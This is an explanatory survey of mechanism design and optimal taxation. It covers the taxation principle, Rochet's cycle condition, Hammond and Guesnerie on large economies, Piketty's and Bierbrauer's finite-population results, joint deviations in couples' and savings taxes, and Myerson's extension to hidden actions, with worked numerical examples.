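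Conversely, if no cycle of types has a positive sum, we can construct the agent's utility U. Choose a starting type and set its utility to zero. Along any chain of types from there to θ, each step adds the extra worth of the earlier type's outcome to the later type. Let U(θ) be the supremum of the resulting sums. It is finite because a final step back to the starting type turns any chain into a cycle, whose sum cannot exceed zero. Any chain that ends at θ′ can continue to θ, so U(θ) is at least U(θ′) + v(x(θ′), θ) − v(x(θ′), θ′), which is the incentive constraint. Type θ then pays v(x(θ), θ) − U(θ).

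Given the starting type's payoff, these are the lowest payoffs the plan allows. In the shop, we can start from an imaginary customer who values nothing and buys nothing. The low type then gets 0, and the high type, reached through the low type, gets 15 − 10 = 5. The seller can therefore charge up to 19 for two units, the price in the most profitable mechanism found earlier.

In *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, Rochet (2024) recalls that his 1987 result extended a theorem by the mathematician Tyrrell Rockafellar, who was visiting Paris and encouraged the project. Later work has looked for cases with a simpler test. Under single crossing with one characteristic, it is enough to check that higher types get more. Michael Saks and Lan Yu proved that checking pairs of types is enough if there are finitely many outcomes and the set of types is convex, meaning that it includes every type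 between any two of its members. Their theorem does not apply to the example with goods a, b and c because there are no types between A, B and C.

### When payoffs are not linear in money

The subtraction v(x, θ) − U(θ) used so far does not work for Mirrlees's taxpayers. Nöldeke and Samuelson replace it with the highest charge at which x would still give type θ the payoff U(θ). As before, T*(x) is the largest of these charges over all types.

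Suppose, for instance, that a person of ability θ who earns x and consumes c has the payoff ln c − x/θ. That person gets U(θ) by earning x and consuming e^(U(θ) + x/θ). At each income x, the most generous schedule compatible with U therefore lets people consume the smallest of these amounts over all abilities, and the tax is x minus that consumption.

U and T* still determine each other in this setting, and lower charges still mean higher payoffs. Under a strict form of single crossing, a plan is still implementable exactly when higher types get more. But adding a constant to every charge can now change behaviour. Suppose a hotel has basic and better rooms. Guests of type A would pay 20 dollars extra for the better room if the basic room were free, and 15 cents less for each dollar that the basic room costs. Guests of type B would always pay 10 extra. The hotel wants A in the better room,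 because such guests write reviews, and B in the basic one. If the basic room costs 40, A would pay 14 extra, so a price gap of 12 sorts the guests correctly. If it costs 80, A would pay only 8 extra, which is less than B would pay, so no gap works.

The hotel therefore has to keep the basic room below about 67, even if every guest would stay at a higher price. When payoffs are linear in money, a principal who likes higher charges raises all of them until some type is about to leave. Nöldeke and Samuelson construct a case in which the best tariff leaves every type strictly better off than staying away. This cannot happen if the principal, unlike the hotel, cares only about actions and money and not about which type takes which action.

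Rochet's sums fail here as well, because an action's value in money now depends on how much the agent is already paying. Tian and Hu (2024), in *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer*, replace the sums with a chain of indifferences. Suppose B has the basic room at 40. A would be equally happy with that room at 40 or the better room at 54. The cycle ends with B, who would pay at most 50 for the better room and so does not gain by taking it at 54. The plan therefore passes. If B starts with the basic room at 80, A is indifferent between that and the better room at 88. B would pay up to 90 for the better room, so the plan fails. Tian and Hu prove that a plan is implementable if and only if there is some starting type and payoff from which it passes for all cycles. When payoffs are linear in money, the starting payoff does not matter and the test reduces to Rochet's.

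### Searching over tariffs or over payoffs

Since U and T* determine each other, a principal looking for the best tariff can solve for either one. With a single good, solving for the tariff directly is simple. Rochet and Stole describe a method due to Robert Wilson in which the seller treats each successive unit as a separate market. For the q-th unit, the seller counts the buyers who would buy it at each price and picks the price that earns the most on that unit. The method requires each buyer's demand curve to cross the schedule of unit prices only once.

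Rochet and Choné explain why this approach does not carry over easily to several goods. Rewriting profit in terms of prices brings in the second derivatives of the price schedule, and the best schedule is almost never smooth enough to have them everywhere. They search for U instead, as Mirrlees had done for income tax, so that the seller's profit depends only on U and its slopes. But U must be convex, and the solution that would otherwise be best usually violates this condition. The seller then sells the same product to many different buyers. When buyers' tastes are spread evenly over a square, the seller offers full variety at the top of the range and little choice at the bottom. Ivar Ekeland and Santiago Moreno-Bromberg later found a mistake in the exact shape that Rochet and Choné had proposed, though Rochet notes that this pattern still holds.

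Chen and Gui (2026), in *A Tale of Two Monopolies*, return to solving for prices. They let the seller price every bundle, including fractions of goods, and use the fact that no small change in the price of any set of bundles can raise revenue at the optimum. For two goods with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this condition is enough to find the best price list, which charges two thirds for either good and about 0.86 for both. They point out that raising the price of some bundles changes revenue by as much as giving buyers a higher payoff does, but in the opposite direction. Whether to solve for prices or payoffs is thus a matter of convenience. In tax theory, Spiritus, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal taxation with multiple incomes and types*, use both a method that varies the tax schedule and one that varies the mechanism.

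## Hammond and Guesnerie: one tax schedule for a whole population

The proof of the taxation principle is for one agent, but a tax authority deals with millions, whose combined taxes must cover the government's spending. Peter Hammond's *Straightforward Individual Incentive Compatibility in Large Economies* (1979) and Roger Guesnerie's work from 1981 onwards showed that the principle still holds if the population is so large that no single person affects the totals. A single tax schedule can then achieve whatever a direct mechanism can, as long as the mechanism treats everyone who makes the same report the same way.

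### When one report cannot move the totals

Economists model such a population as a continuum, in which each person is like a single point on a line. Removing one point does not change the line's length. The distribution of reports, ν, gives the share of the population that reports each type. A mechanism is anonymous if a person's action and charge depend only on their own report and on ν. The action and charge that follow a report of θ′ are written g(θ′, ν).

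As Córdoba and Hammond (1998) explain in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*, one person's false report leaves the distribution in a continuum as it was. Someone of type θ who reports θ′ therefore gets g(θ′, ν), with the same ν as after an honest report. By varying the report, this person can reach every element of the set

B(ν) = {g(θ′, ν) : θ′ is a possible type}.

Everyone chooses from the same set B(ν), because its definition includes neither the person's name nor their true type. Reporting truthfully is optimal for type θ, whatever the others report, exactly when g(θ, ν) is θ's favourite element of B(ν) for every ν. A truthful anonymous mechanism thus amounts to one common set of choices for each distribution ν. The converse holds for the same reason as with one agent. With ν fixed, the one-agent proof turns B(ν) into a tariff, which must again place prohibitive charges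 on actions outside the set.

In the earlier example, half the people have ability 20 and half have ability 40, and the government could tax the able 2.5 and pay the others 2.5 while incomes stayed at 20 and 40. If only 40 per cent are able, the two tax bills can still differ by 5, and the budget balances at a tax of 3 and a benefit of 2. The government can ask everybody's ability, count the answers and publish the schedule that fits the count. No single person can change the schedule by lying, so each person takes it as given.

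Mas-Colell and Vives (1993), in *Implementation in Economies with a Continuum of Agents*, apply the same idea to a cartel of many firms. The manager wants to hold total output at the monopoly level but does not know each firm's costs. The manager therefore gives every firm an equal share of the monopoly revenue and an equal duty to produce, and lets the firms trade duties at a common price. Suppose the cost of producing q units is q²/2 for half the firms and q² for the other half, and the monopoly output is 3 units per firm. If the price of a unit of duty is 4, the low-cost firms produce 4 units and the high-cost firms 2, which averages 3. Every firm then faces the same tariff, which pays an equal share of the revenue, plus 4 for each unit the firm produces above 3 or minus 4 for each unit below.

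The manager calculates the price of 4 from the costs that the firms report, so a firm's influence on the price depends on the size of the cartel. In a cartel of two firms, one of each kind, suppose the low-cost firm reports costs a fifth above its true costs. The price rises to 4.5, the firm produces 3.75 units, and its profit rises by about 0.34. In a cartel of a hundred firms, the same lie changes the price by less than 0.01 and reduces the firm's profit by about 0.21. Smaller lies still increase its profit, but very little. According to Novikov's *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Roberts and Postlewaite proved in 1976 that the gain from influencing prices in this way tends to zero as an economy grows by replication.

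Mas-Colell and Vives assume that the designer already knows the distribution of types. Córdoba and Hammond find this hard to believe of a designer who cannot observe anyone's type. In a continuum, the incentive constraints are the same whether the government knows the distribution or works it out from the reports, but the assumption does affect the budget. A government that knows the distribution can publish its schedule in advance and be sure that the budget will balance. If a government publishes the tax and benefit of 2.5 in the belief that half the population is able, when only 40 per cent are, it loses 500 dollars per head.

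The models treat this risk differently. Mirrlees and Guesnerie require the budget to balance only at the intended outcome. Mas-Colell and Vives interpret this as a form of commitment, since people must believe that the government would honour the schedule even if it had to bring in resources from outside. They require their own mechanisms to balance the budget for every possible distribution of reports.

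### Guesnerie: a reason to have taxes

Mirrlees had assumed that the tax would depend on income alone and be the same for everyone. Hammond derived this as a theorem, at least for large populations, and Guesnerie used the theorem to defend taxation against an old criticism. Guesnerie's argument first circulated as a University of Bonn discussion paper in 1981 and became the opening chapter of a book, *A Contribution to the Pure Theory of Taxation*, in 1995.

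In that chapter, *Institutional economics of taxation* (1995), Guesnerie notes that pure theorists have often seen real taxes as makeshift. Taxes on earnings and purchases distort people's choices, but a lump-sum tax does not, because a person owes the same amount whatever they do. These theorists, in a tradition going back to Léon Walras and Henry George, concluded that a better system could replace the existing one. But a lump-sum tax that redistributes must depend on private characteristics such as ability, and the authority can use only mechanisms whose outcomes it can verify.

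Guesnerie therefore compares taxes with every other mechanism that meets this requirement. The next chapter, *Positive economics* (1995), restates the answer. If the authority can observe what households buy from and sell to firms, then under certain conditions the achievable outcomes are the same as those of tax systems that mix linear and nonlinear taxes. A linear tax has the same rate on every unit, like a sales tax, while the rate of a nonlinear tax changes with the amount, as in most income taxes. Under those conditions, the best mixed tax system does as well as the best anonymous mechanism, so asking households for more information would not improve the result.

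Hammond (1987), in *Markets as Constraints*, explains the linear part by the fact that people can trade with each other without the authority's knowledge. In the shop that charges 10 for one unit and 18 for two, two low-type customers could buy a pair together and pay 9 each. Hammond calls an allocation multilaterally incentive compatible if no finite group can gain by combining false reports with hidden trades. An allocation meets this condition if everyone faces the same linear prices for goods that people can exchange, and people whom the authority cannot tell apart have the same set of choices. Under further assumptions these requirements are also necessary, so quantity discounts are possible only on things that customers cannot trade with each other.

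Later in the book, Guesnerie uses only linear taxes, mainly because nonlinear schedules are hard to handle in a general model. Guesnerie thinks this simplification loses little realism, since real tax systems are nonlinear mostly in the income tax, and even that has only a few marginal rates.

The result gives one schedule for the whole population because the mechanism is anonymous. Without anonymity, the government could publish one schedule for Smith and another for Jones. Each would still face a tariff, because the one-agent proof applies to each person separately, but no common schedule would describe the system. Mas-Colell and Vives allow for intermediate cases by specifying which types each person can claim. If people can only claim types within their own publicly known class, each class has its own schedule, as with the cinema's student tickets. In the extreme case, each person is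 a separate class and has a separate schedule.

### Two people and a known total

When there are few people, a single report changes the distribution, and the government can use this. Thomas Piketty showed how in 1993. The idea works in the running example if there are two people and everyone knows that one has ability 20 and the other 40, but not who is who.

The government asks both for their ability. Anyone who reports 20 must earn 20, and anyone who reports 40 must earn 40. If the reports differ, the person who reported 40 pays 5 to the other. If they agree, no money changes hands. The payoffs are:

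| | Other person reports 20 | Other person reports 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability 20, honest | 10 | 15 |
| Ability 20, lying | −5 | 0 |
| Ability 40, honest | 15 | 20 |
| Ability 40, lying | 15 | 20 |

Neither person can gain by lying, whatever the other reports, so both tell the truth and each ends up with 15. The government could not reach this equal split when it saw only income, and even the best tariff leaves the less able person with about 13.3. An able person who cuts back to an income of 20 gets no benefit here, because two reports of 20 cannot both be true.

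*On the Optimality of Optimal Income Taxation* (Bierbrauer 2010) explains why this result was awkward for tax theory. Piketty's construction works for any finite number of people, as long as the government knows how many have each ability. In a country of a million, a single lie makes the count wrong by one, so the government can tell that somebody lied, which it cannot do in a continuum. The results for ever larger finite populations therefore never approach the result for the continuum, which is supposed to approximate them.

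Dierker and Haller's *Tax systems and direct mechanisms in large finite economies* (1990) showed that the equivalence between taxes and anonymous mechanisms has a counterpart in large finite populations. But as Bierbrauer reads them, they obtain this result by considering only simple mechanisms, in which a person's action and charge depend on that person's report alone. This restriction excludes the two-person scheme. Bierbrauer argues that if the income tax is optimal only because the analyst has excluded better mechanisms, then Mirrlees's problem is as contrived as the older models that ruled out lump-sum taxes by assumption.

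One could object that Piketty's scheme depends on a jump, in which one report too many changes the terms for everybody. Mas-Colell and Vives require mechanisms to respond continuously to the distribution of reports, which rules out such jumps in a large population. They prove that the equilibria of large random samples are then close to those of the continuum, and give an example in which this fails without continuity.

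Bierbrauer instead changes what the government knows. Suppose each person's ability is drawn independently, so the government would learn nothing about one person's ability from knowing everyone else's. In the example, each of the two people is now equally likely to have ability 20 or 40, and both may have the same ability. A less able person gets 15 if the other is able and 10 if not, which averages 12.5. An able person averages 17.5. These averages equal the payoffs under a simple tariff that taxes an income of 40 by 2.5 and pays 2.5 to anyone who earns 20. As long as payoffs are linear in money, the government can replace each charge with its average over the other person's possible reports without changing either person's incentives.

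The two-person scheme always balances its budget, since money only moves from one person to the other, but the tariff collects a surplus of 5 if both people are able and falls short by 5 if neither is. The equivalence therefore holds for a small population if the budget only has to balance on average, but not if it has to balance in every case. With more people the difference per head shrinks, because the share of each type comes closer to what the government expects. For a million people, the tariff's typical surplus or deficit would be about 2.50 dollars per head.

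Bierbrauer's theorem also covers payoffs that are not linear in money and mechanisms in which a person's assigned income depends on the others' reports. The others' reports are then a kind of lottery to each person, so the question is whether the government gains by exposing people to risk. Risk helped in Strausz's example of the two workers because the worker tempted to take the other's contract disliked risk more. Bierbrauer instead assumes that the able, who are tempted to imitate the less able, mind risk no more than the less able do. Adding risk to the less able's terms would then hurt the people the government wants to help at least as much as it deters imitators.

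The theorem also assumes that redistribution is desirable and that the burden of raising an extra dollar of revenue never falls as total revenue grows. Under these assumptions, an income tax is the best of all mechanisms for any number of people, even though truthful reporting only has to be each person's best choice on average over the others' reports. Piketty's scheme meets a stricter requirement, that truthful reporting be a best choice whatever the others report.

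The disagreement is about whether the government knows the exact number of people of each type. It might in a small village, but no national tax authority can estimate the distribution of ability to within one person. Bierbrauer's assumption is therefore more reasonable for national taxes, and it supports using the continuum.

### Price lists made from other people's reports

Each person in the two-person scheme faces a tariff that is determined by the other person's report, so neither can change their own tariff. If the other reports 20, an income of 20 is untaxed and an income of 40 carries a tax of 5. If the other reports 40, an income of 20 brings a benefit of 5 and an income of 40 is untaxed.

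Auctions of several items work the same way. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction allocates the items to maximise their total value to the bidders. With two bidders, each one's price for a bundle is the value that the other loses by not having it. Suppose the first bidder values item a at 6, item b at 5 and both together at 9, and the second values them at 5, 2 and 8. If the second bidder takes a, the first is left with b, which it values at 4 less than both. The second bidder's price list is therefore 4 for a, 3 for b and 9 for both, and its best choice is a. The first bidder's list, which comes from the second's values, is 6 for a, 3 for b and 8 for both. Its best choice is b, so the two choices are compatible.

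Shahar Dobzinski, in *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*, asks how much information it takes to specify which list a bidder faces. The taxation complexity of a mechanism is the base-2 logarithm of the number of lists a bidder might see, which is the number of bits needed to name one. A tariff fixed in advance needs no bits because there is only one list, while the two-person tax scheme needs one bit. Taxation complexity does not depend on the length of each list, which was the subject of the result by Dughmi and colleagues.

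Dobzinski proves that if bidders can have any valuations, the taxation complexity is at most the number of bits the participants must exchange to run the mechanism. An auction that needs little communication therefore cannot tailor its price lists closely to the other bidders' reports. The converse also roughly holds. Two bidders can name each other's price lists and announce what they want, which takes few bits if there are few lists. But a bidder may like several bundles equally well, and the rule for choosing among them can be complicated. Dobzinski constructs an auction in which naming the list takes one bit, but breaking ties takes exponentially many bits in the number of items.

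The first result can fail if valuations are restricted. Suppose that raising the price of one item never makes a bidder give up another item whose price has not changed. The communication needed by the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction then grows only polynomially with the number of items. But there are so many possible price lists that naming one takes exponentially many bits. The auction can find each bidder's best bundle without determining the whole list.

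In markets for several goods, lists made from other people's reports help prices respond to demand, which fixed lists do poorly. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied trading rules for finitely many people that are anonymous and voluntary, always balance, and make honesty a dominant strategy. They also required that nobody can change other people's trades without changing their own. Under these rules, people can trade only in proportions fixed beforehand, so prices do not respond to how much people want to trade, and adding more traders does not remove the inefficiency.

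Córdoba and Hammond get around this by giving up anonymity. They set one trader aside to absorb whatever the others leave over, and divide the rest into two groups of similar size. Each group trades at prices calculated from the other group's reports, and pays small transaction fees so that the leftovers are unlikely to ruin the trader who absorbs them. Honesty is not always the best choice under their rules, but for nearly all of the economies they consider, the probability that it is tends to one as the number of traders grows, and the outcome approaches that of an ordinary competitive market.

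### Who came first

Economists do not agree on whom to credit for the taxation principle. Bierbrauer cites Hammond or Guesnerie for a proof, while Martimort and Stole name Guesnerie and Rochet. In a survey comparing this literature with the theory of active systems, which Vladimir Burkov founded in Moscow, Novikov points to a much earlier idea. Novikov belongs to Burkov's school and so has a stake in the question, but states the rules used to assign priority, which go by the date of first publication and treat the problem statement, the result and the proof separately.

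Burkov formulated what the school calls the fair play principle in 1969. A journal article with Alexander Lerner followed in 1970, and an English version in 1971. In this setting, a central body asks enterprises about their private circumstances and assigns each a production plan. Under fair play, each enterprise faces a set of plans that its own report cannot change, and the central body gives it the plan from that set that would suit it best if its report were true. The enterprise then has no reason to misreport.

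This step from a set of choices to a truthful mechanism is one half of the taxation principle. The other half is that every truthful mechanism has this form. Novikov attributes the full equivalence, for a finite number of agents, to a theorem Burkov and Enaleev published in 1985. Their proof takes the set of choices to be everything an agent could obtain by changing its own report, the same construction as B(ν). Hammond published the equivalence for large populations in 1979, and Rochet's paper on tariffs and indirect utility also appeared in 1985.

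Going by these dates, Burkov and Lerner preceded the economists on the first half, as well as Gibbard's first version of the revelation principle in 1973. Vickrey's 1961 auction had already made honesty safe in this way, and Novikov acknowledges that fair play came later. Hammond and Guesnerie contributed the claim that one schedule can serve a whole population, whereas Burkov's sets contain plans, may differ from one enterprise to another, and may depend on what the others report.

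Burkov's school and Western economists do not seem to have borrowed from each other. After 1971 the school published little original work in English for a long time, though a translated edition of its main journal continued to appear. In the 1970s and 1980s, Western economists including Martin Weitzman and Bengt Holmström analysed the Soviet system of production targets and bonuses without citing Burkov. A 2021 survey by Burkov and two colleagues does not cite those Western papers.

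## Tariffs that must forbid choices, and taxes that cannot

The tariffs in the proofs so far put a prohibitive charge on every action that the mechanism assigns to nobody. With a single income tax this hardly matters, because somebody earns almost every income, so the tariff prohibits little. When the tariff covers several things at once, such as the earnings of two spouses, or work and saving, the combinations that the mechanism assigns may be a small part of the possible ones. The tariff that Hammond's theorem guarantees can then permit only a short list of combinations and prohibit the rest. Real tax authorities mostly tax each thing at its own rate and let people combine them as they like.

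### Two taxes in place of one tariff

Suppose each household in a town can own a car, a van, both or neither. Every house has one parking space, so a second vehicle blocks the street, and the town wants type A households to own only a van and type B households only a car. Each type values its intended vehicle at $500 a year, the other vehicle at $400, both together at $1,100 and neither at $0.

A joint tariff works. The town can charge 7 for owning both vehicles and nothing for any other choice. Now suppose that the town can only levy a tax k₁ on cars and a tax k₂ on vans. A household of type A already has a van, and a car would add 6 to its payoff, so k₁ must be at least 6 to deter it. But type B gives up its car if k₁ is more than 5. The same reasoning with the types swapped requires k₂ to be at least 6 and at most 5. The table gives a household's net payoff from each choice:

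| | Intended vehicle | Other vehicle | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of 7 for both | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Tax of 5 on each vehicle | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tax of 6 on each vehicle | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

With separate taxes, the charge for both plus the charge for neither always equals the charge for a car alone plus the charge for a van alone. The town's plan requires the first sum to exceed the second by at least 1. A lump-sum payment to every household would not help, since it changes all four charges by the same amount.

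The taxation principle still holds here, because it guarantees only that some charge exists for each combination, and 7 is such a charge. The charge for a combination need not split into a part for cars and a part for vans. As Spiritus and colleagues point out, choosing a tax schedule is equivalent to choosing an incentive compatible plan only if nothing else restricts the schedule.

### Correct marginal rates, wrong choices

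Mirrlees proposed a method for designing such taxes in 1976. The analyst first finds the best plan with a direct mechanism. At each person's intended bundle, each good has a wedge, the gap between what one more unit costs the economy and what it is worth to that person. The government then sets the marginal tax on each good, the tax on the next unit, equal to that good's wedge. If people differ only in ability, and the ability of the person meant to have a given amount of each good can be inferred from that amount, every good gets its own tax schedule.

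Renes and Zoutman (2014), in *When a Price is Enough*, show that this recipe can fail. In their example, spouses have the same ability, and couples differ only in that ability. Couples prefer one partner to specialise in paid work. The government wants both to earn the same, perhaps because children benefit from time with both parents and the parents give this too little weight.

A numerical version shows what goes wrong. Suppose the spouses in a couple of ability θ earn x₁ and x₂, in thousands of dollars, at an effort cost of x₁²/(2θ) + x₂²/(2θ) + 3x₁x₂/θ, where the last term is the strain of both working. The government wants each spouse to earn 0.2θ. The recipe gives a flat tax of 20 per cent on each spouse's earnings, and no couple gains by copying the earnings of a couple with a different ability.

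A couple of ability 100 should therefore earn 20 each. It would pay 8 in tax, have an effort cost of 16 and end up with 16. If one spouse earns 40 and the other earns nothing, the tax is still 8, but the effort cost falls to 8 and the couple ends up with 24. A direct mechanism would not have offered this choice, because no couple should have unequal earnings. Economists call the switch to unequal earnings a joint deviation, since the couple changes both spouses' earnings at once.

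Hammond's tariff would ban unequal earnings outright, but a tax on both incomes together can discourage them with a surcharge instead. With money measured in thousands of dollars, a couple of ability θ gains d²/(2θ) by splitting the same total earnings unequally, where d is the gap between the two incomes. If no couple has an ability below 20, adding a surcharge of 0.025d² to the flat tax ensures that no couple gains from a gap. The surcharge is 25 dollars for a gap of 1,000 dollars and 40,000 dollars for a gap of 40,000 dollars.

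### When marginal rates are enough

Renes and Zoutman derive three conditions for a smooth tax to implement a plan:

- the tax on each intended bundle leaves that person exactly the intended consumption;
- every marginal tax rate equals the wedge;
- in every direction, including changes to several goods at once, the person's indifference curves bend more sharply than the budget constraint does.

The flat tax on couples meets the first two conditions and fails the third when one spouse's earnings replace the other's. The third condition only compares a bundle with its close neighbours, so the three conditions are not sufficient, although Renes and Zoutman present them as necessary and sufficient. If the surcharge on unequal earnings levelled off at 2,500 dollars, all three would still hold at equal earnings, but the couple of ability 100 would specialise because specialising is worth 8,000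 dollars to them.

Checking the conditions requires a complete solution of the tax problem, which can rarely be written as a formula. Renes and Zoutman therefore identify two classes of problem in which the recipe is known to work without checking them.

In one class where the recipe works, the plan is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other feasible and incentive compatible plan makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The class also requires that nobody's choices directly harm others and that the tax does not peak at an intended bundle. If a small joint deviation benefits a couple, the opposite deviation benefits it about equally, and at least one of the two does not reduce tax revenue. That deviation makes the couple better off and nobody worse off, so the plan could not have been efficient. For example, the couple of ability 100 gains 8,000 dollars from specialising and pays the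 same tax. The argument covers only small deviations, because a large deviation and its opposite could both reduce revenue.

Any government whose objective rises with each person's payoff will choose an efficient plan, so its plan belongs to this class if the other two requirements hold. The town's plan does not belong to the class. It makes sense only because second vehicles harm the neighbours. If parking were no problem and each vehicle cost society a fixed amount, every household would gain by buying a second vehicle at cost if that amount were below 6, and by giving up its only vehicle and keeping the money saved if it were above 5.

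In the other class, the plan assigns every available bundle to somebody. Choosing a bundle is then equivalent to reporting a type, so incentive compatibility is enough for the tax to work. Mirrlees's original model belongs here if ability varies continuously and somebody earns every income. This class also includes cases where the government pursues goals other than people's payoffs.

The two classes are sufficient but not necessary, and they cover most models of optimal taxation but fewer models of selling. A monopolist's profit rises with what buyers pay, so its aims conflict with theirs, and Renes and Zoutman expect it to restrict choice more often by bundling goods. A shop can also restrict choice more easily, because it can decline to sell a bundle.

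### Saving too much and then not working

Renes and Zoutman's classes leave out a case that matters for real taxes, in which people's abilities change randomly over time. People can then save in one period, planning to work less in the next. Kocherlakota (2005), in *Zero Expected Wealth Taxes*, and Albanesi and Sleet (2006), in *Dynamic Optimal Taxation with Private Information*, designed taxes that prevent this.

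A 2004 draft by Kocherlakota contains a two-period example. Everybody can work in the first period, and half the population, chosen by chance, becomes unable to work in the second. The government cannot tell who is really unable. To attach numbers to it, let the payoff in each period be the logarithm of consumption minus half the square of the labour supplied, let a unit of labour earn 50,000 dollars, and let there be no interest. The best incentive compatible plan is then, in thousands of dollars:

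| | Earnings | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| First period, everybody | 59.6 | 41.9 |
| Second period, able to work | 48.5 | 51.6 |
| Second period, unable to work | 0 | 32.3 |

Everybody saves 17.7. In the second period, an able person is just indifferent between working and pretending to be unable.

At these amounts people would like to save more than the plan allows, and the wedge on saving is about 5.3 per cent. The obvious policy would fail here. It taxes savings at 5.3 per cent, whatever the person earns, and makes a payment to people who do not work. With this tax, 17.7 is the right amount to save for someone who intends to work when able. But someone who saves 3.9 more and never works in the second period can consume 38.0 in the first period and 36.0 in the second. This is better for them by about 1 per cent of one period's consumption, so everybody would do it and nobody would be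 left to fund the payments.

Kocherlakota solves this by letting the tax on savings depend on later earnings. In the example, people who do not work pay 23 per cent of their savings and people who work receive 23 per cent. The tax makes saving an extra dollar worth exactly as much as spending it now, whether or not the person goes on to work. Half the people pay and half receive, so the average rate is zero and the tax raises no revenue. Kocherlakota proves the same for any pattern of changing skills, with wealth taxes that may depend on a person's entire history of earnings.

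Albanesi and Sleet's tax requires less information. If each period's shock is independent of the last, and the payoff from consumption does not depend on labour, the tax can depend on current wealth and current earnings alone, because wealth captures what the government needs to know about the past. In a 2004 draft, they prove for a two-period case that a tax on earnings plus a flat tax on wealth cannot implement the plan. In their system the average tax on an extra dollar of wealth can be positive, because the best plan may let wealthier people work less. In their calculations this tax is small, about 2 per cent for people at the borrowing limit and less for everyone else.

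Renes and Zoutman explain that their result does not apply here because someone who saves more today has less reason to work tomorrow. This is like harming another person, the future self, whose work pays for the benefits.

These taxes require the government to see all of people's savings. Kocherlakota notes that somebody who faces no risk of losing the ability to work pays no wealth tax, so everyone else would like to lend their savings to that person off the books. The method also assumes that people with the same earnings history should consume the same amount. Incentive compatibility guarantees this in a single period, but Kocherlakota constructs a two-period example in which two types earn the same at first but should consume different amounts because their skills will differ later.

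### Bans and quotas against prices

The same plan can also be implemented with a ban. Mikhail Golosov and Aleh Tsyvinski proposed an asset test for disability insurance, which lets people claim benefits only if their wealth is below a limit for their age. In the example, the government could tax workers 14.6, pay the same amount to people without work, and refuse the payment to anyone who has saved more than 17.7. Nobody would then save too much in order to stop working, so the government would not have to tax savings.

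The asset test shows the appeal of bans. To set a surcharge, the government must know how much the most tempted person would pay for the unwanted combination. In the town, a charge of 7 fails if some household values having both vehicles at 13, but a ban still works. Renes and Zoutman note that the size of a prohibitive charge can't be read from the best plan and has to be calculated separately.

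Bans can also make up for crude taxes. Guesnerie and Kevin Roberts showed in 1984 that quotas on some goods generally improve welfare even if the government has set its linear taxes optimally. Renes and Zoutman suggest that such restrictions may explain why benefit systems require claimants to apply for jobs, study or enrol in debt counselling. A claimant who took the benefit without searching for a job would be making a joint deviation.

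The main objection to bans is that they punish small mistakes. With the asset test, someone who saves 17.8 instead of 17.7 and then becomes disabled loses the whole payment of 14.6. A couple that must earn equal amounts breaks the rule if one partner works an unplanned extra shift. Bans also require the authority to compare each person's entire bundle with the permitted list, which can be expensive. And people lose the freedom to arrange their own affairs. For these reasons Renes and Zoutman consider Hammond's tariff unrealistic as a tax policy in a market economy.

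A smooth joint tax works under fairly general conditions and avoids most of these drawbacks. Ferey, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2022), in *Sufficient Statistics for Nonlinear Tax Systems with General Across-income Heterogeneity*, study people who differ in one characteristic, which may affect their taste for saving as well as their ability to earn. A tax on earnings and savings together can implement the best plan if the plan varies smoothly, more able people earn more, and everyone strictly prefers their own bundle to anyone else's. The proof starts from a tax with the right marginal rates and makes it rise more steeply around the intended bundles until nobody gains by deviating. The surcharge on unequal earnings works the same way. The proof establishes that such a tax exists but doesn't show how high it has to be. Requiring strict preference also excludes cases like Kocherlakota's, in which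 able people are indifferent between working and not working.

### Taxing several incomes or goods

More recent work suggests that unwanted combinations are less of a problem if people differ in several ways. In Renes and Zoutman's example, the intended bundles form a line, because couples differ only in ability and both spouses should earn the same. If the spouses' abilities vary separately, the intended pairs of incomes can fill an area, leaving few unwanted pairs for the tax to deter. Spiritus and colleagues, including Renes and Zoutman, calculate the best tax for such couples from American earnings data. They find that pairs of incomes with the same tax bill lie on nearly straight, parallel lines. A joint tax that counts only about 47 per cent of the wife's income does almost as well as the best schedule. Her income counts for less mainly because the model assumes that wives' work responds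 more to taxes than husbands' does.

This result depends on assumptions that exclude the difficult cases. Couples in the calculation do not gain by specialising, unlike those in Renes and Zoutman's example. Spiritus and colleagues also assume that people with slightly different characteristics choose slightly different incomes, which rules out jumps that would leave some combinations unused. They rule out bunching too, in which different types get the same bundle. William Dodds showed in 2023 that bunching is optimal for a government that cares almost exclusively about the worst-off.

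Doligalski and colleagues find that, with several goods, a government that can tax income does not need to tax the goods as well if three conditions hold. People's tastes must not affect how much they value an extra dollar, the government must not favour people because of their tastes, and tastes must be unrelated to ability. If any of these fails, changing the prices of goods can help.

Consider a model with two levels of ability, in which the less able cannot earn anything. If people with a strong need for some good, such as healthcare, have to cut back on it to afford the basics, the best policy is to subsidise small purchases and tax large ones. The government can do this by giving everybody some of the good free and taxing what they buy on top. This free quota and tax together form an ordinary tariff, which forbids nothing.

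If tastes are related to ability, the government may also want to charge the less able a lower price. It can do this only if the income tax leaves able people better off working than claiming the discount. A government that redistributes as much as possible through the income tax leaves no room for the discount, so everyone has to face the same prices for the good. A government with a weaker preference for redistribution should tax the able less and offer a means-tested subsidy, so that the price depends on the buyer's income.

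## Hidden actions: why one tariff can fail where a menu works

The taxes on couples, savers and vehicle owners all depended on things the authority could see, but an employer often sees less. When a salesperson wins an order, the employer cannot tell whether hard work or an easy customer brought it in, so pay can depend only on the order. Merging several schedules into one can then change what people do, although it was harmless when the principal saw the action.

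### From reports to menus

Myerson extended the revelation principle to hidden actions in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (1982). For a report of θ, write x(θ) for the action that the direct mechanism recommends, t_θ for the schedule it assigns, and t_θ(y) for the charge on outcome y in that schedule. Let p(y | x, θ) be the probability of outcome y when type θ takes action x. Under a schedule t, the agent expects the payoff

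V(x, t, θ) = v(x, θ) − Σ p(y | x, θ) t(y),

where the sum runs over all outcomes, and v(x, θ) is negative if the action is costly effort. The mechanism is incentive compatible if, for all types θ and θ′ and every action x′,

V(x(θ), t_θ, θ) ≥ V(x′, t_θ′, θ).

The agent must not gain by misreporting, by disobeying the recommendation, or by doing both at once.

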